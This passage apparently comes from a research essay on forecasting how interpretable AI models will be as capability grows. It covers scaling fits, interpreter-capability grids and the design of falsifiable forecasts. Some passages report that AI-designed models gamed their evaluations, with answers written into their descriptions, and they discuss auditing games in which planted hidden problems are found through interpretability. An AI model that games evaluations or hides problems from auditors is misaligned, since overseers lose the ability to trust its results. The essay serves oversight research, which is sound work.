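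A change in the trend can cause a far bigger error. Extending the line for non-reasoning models to November 2026 gives a value between 146 and 147, about 27 points too low. Even in hindsight, the size and timing of the change depend on the analysis. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, an earlier study with data from December 2021 onward, placed the change in April 2024. It estimated growth of about 8 points a year before that date and 15 after.

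Loss can be very predictable when every model follows the same recipe. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Guide Labs predicted the loss of its 8-billion-parameter model to within 0.11 from much smaller models. Even that error would be about 4% for a model with a loss of 2.5, which is equivalent to a factor of two in compute if loss shrinks as *C*^(−0.06). The method is also little help for forecasting another company's next model, which may have a new design, tokenizer and training set.

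### From a capability score to interpretability

The index is weakest on the second link. If the trend continues, the record should be around 182 in November 2027, but nobody can say what that implies for explanation scores or circuit sizes, because researchers have rarely measured either in models whose index scores are well established.

Open models could supply part of the missing data. Meta's Llama models range from 96.0 for LLaMA-7B to 133.0 for Llama 4 Maverick, and Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 31B scores 142.4. A team could apply one tool to all of them. However, the current record is more than 30 points above Gemma 4 31B, or over two years of progress at the recent pace, so a forecast for the frontier would have to extrapolate far beyond these models.

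A forecast over such a distance depends on the shape of the relationship between interpretability and the index. Epoch AI warns that other quantities need not change in proportion to the index. When the index launched, a 5-point gain went with roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, a year's progress of 14 points multiplies the horizon by about seven. Interpretability would decline linearly with the index if it fell by a fixed amount with every doubling of the horizon, but if it fell by a fixed amount with every extra hour, each 5-point gain would bring about twice the decline of the one before. Measurements of weak models might not show which is true, because their horizons are short and the declines would be small either way.

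The evidence for the second link is strongest for parameters and training tokens, provided the models belong to one family. In the Guide Labs experiment, a formula with separate terms for size and data fitted the small models better than compute alone did, although compute predicted the held-out 8-billion-parameter model better on some measures. A developer also knows the planned size and data of its next model, while outsiders often don't. A forecast of monitorability also needs to include the amount of reasoning, whichever measure it uses, because equally capable models can reveal different amounts in their written reasoning.

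A developer forecasting the transparency of its own next model should therefore use parameters and tokens, and can check the result against a fit to compute. For forecasts about the most capable models from all companies, the index is the most promising measure, but it can't support a numerical forecast until someone collects the interpretability data.

### When the observer changes too

Both links assume that the interpreter stays the same, but the tools keep improving. One recent tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. It averages how activity at many positions in a text affects what comes later, but some of those positions add mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens, which sorts the activity into clusters, fits a separate map to each, and mostly discards the clusters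 that give poor readings. In their preliminary tests, it revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens.

A model studied with both lenses would look more interpretable with the newer one, even though the model had not changed. In the earlier example, if next year's tools added 0.10 to every model's score, the forecast would be 0.56 instead of 0.46. A plot that measures each model with the best tool available at the time therefore combines changes in the models with changes in the tools.

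AI interpreters tend to improve along with the models they study, so their ability is more closely tied to the capability axis. This is relevant to Hubinger's suspicion that the final fall in Olah's curve was "just an artifact of using a human overseer". He offered no experiment in support, but his idea suggests using the gap between the interpreter's capability and the subject model's as the horizontal axis instead.

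The case for using the capability gap between interpreter and subject is that it explains why people and AI systems might get different results from the same models. Human ability stays roughly constant, so the gap widens for a person with each new model, but it stays the same for an AI interpreter that is always 10 index points behind its subject. If a wider gap reduces interpretability, then interpretability should fall for the person and hold steady for the AI.

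This also provides a test. When interpreter and subject improve by the same amount, the gap doesn't change, so interpretability shouldn't either. In this invented grid, it does:

| Subject's capability | Interpreter at 140 | Interpreter at 150 | Interpreter at 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 150 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| 160 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.48 |

Along the diagonal, where the interpreter and the subject are equally capable, interpretability falls from 0.60 to 0.54 to 0.48 as both improve. A better interpreter helps, but not enough to offset the effect of a better subject. OpenAI's neuron study found a similar pattern, in which scores fell sharply with larger subjects and rose slowly with larger explaining models.

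*Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) found the opposite when a model acted as its own interpreter. The researchers trained small adapters for four Qwen-2.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, that let each model describe in words what a pattern in its own activity represents. They scored each description by whether it led back to the correct topic. Without training, the method put the correct topic among the top 100 candidates less than 2% of the time at every model size, but with training it improved as the models grew.

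Larger models might do better because they know more about the topics. To check this, the researchers also had each model describe the topics directly, without naming them, and scored those descriptions the same way. The direct descriptions stopped improving at an intermediate size, while self-interpretation improved faster, so greater knowledge doesn't account for the whole gain. The study covers one model family, and recognising a topic is much easier than explaining a mechanism. But the four models' scores differed even though the gap was zero for all of them, so the gap alone can't predict this measure.

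Until someone fills in a grid like the one above with real models, recording the capability of the interpreter and the subject separately is safer than recording only the gap between them. Readers can still calculate the gap from the two numbers, which they couldn't recover from the gap alone.

General capability may also be the wrong measure of an AI interpreter. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a post of December 2025, proposes training AI assistants specifically to understand other models. In one such system, an encoder reduces a model's activity to a short list of concepts, and a separate decoder has to answer questions about the model's behaviour from that list alone. An assistant like this could become far better at interpreting than we would expect from its score on a general index. The interpreter's method matters too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026)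 compares an agent that investigates each component of a model with a simpler system, in which Claude Opus 4.1 receives a fixed set of experimental results and explains them in a single pass. If a forecast named only the AI model, readers could not tell which of these systems it covered.

An AI assistant might predict a model's behaviour perfectly but be unable to explain it to anyone. In that case, the gap in understanding that matters is between the assistant and its human reader. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* suggests rewarding assistants for how well people do with the help of their answers.

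Scores from an AI reader can also be gamed. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) uses AI to design models that other AI agents can understand, for use on tables of data, and scores each design on 157 tests not used during development. Some designs scored much lower on these than on the development tests, and some had answers to the development tests written into their descriptions.

### Writing a forecast that could fail

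A developer could make a sound forecast with a single model family. It would train models from 100 million to 8 billion parameters with one recipe, vary the amount of training text at each size, and hold back a model with 30 billion parameters. It would then fit interpretability with separate terms for model size and amount of text. Before anyone examined the largest model, the developer would publish a prediction for it, such as a score of 0.65 with a range from 0.60 to 0.70. A score of 0.50 would count against the forecast, as would any score predicted better by assuming no change from the 8-billion-parameter model.

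The measure must allow scores to rise or fall. Gao writes in *An Ambitious Vision* that the strongest tests of understanding give every existing technique a score of zero, so they can't yet reveal a trend. The DeepMind team had a different problem with sparse autoencoders. Reconstruction error kept falling, but the team couldn't tell how much a lower error mattered. It now thinks it would have learned faster by testing the autoencoders on practical tasks. A measure of how well people predict a model's behaviour avoids both problems, as long as researchers subtract what people can guess without help.

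The forecast should also give the date and version of every tool, including any AI interpreter. Some tools have to be trained on each new model, so freezing them means keeping the same training procedure and budget. For an autoencoder, the same budget could mean the same number of features for every model or the same share of each model's training compute. Fixing the number of features puts large models at a much greater disadvantage. Researchers could then measure the new model with the frozen tools, to see whether models themselves had become harder to interpret, and again with the latest tools, to see what an auditor could do.

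Amodei's goal for 2027 could become a forecast in the same way. Hubinger's 2019 post describes an "auditing game" between two researchers. One secretly alters a network, perhaps so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle, and the other has to find the change using only interpretability tools. Anthropic has since run a version with language models, in which several teams found the planted problem, some with the help of interpretability. The forecast might be that by the end of 2027, auditors will find at least 80% of planted problems within three days, with few false alarms, in models that score above 175 on the index.

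Other auditors should attempt the same task without access to the model's internals. If they found 78% of the problems, interpretability would have contributed very little, even though the forecast came true. Planted problems may also be easier to find than problems that arise on their own in training, especially ones the model is trying to hide, so a high score in the game would be weaker evidence than Amodei's goal requires.
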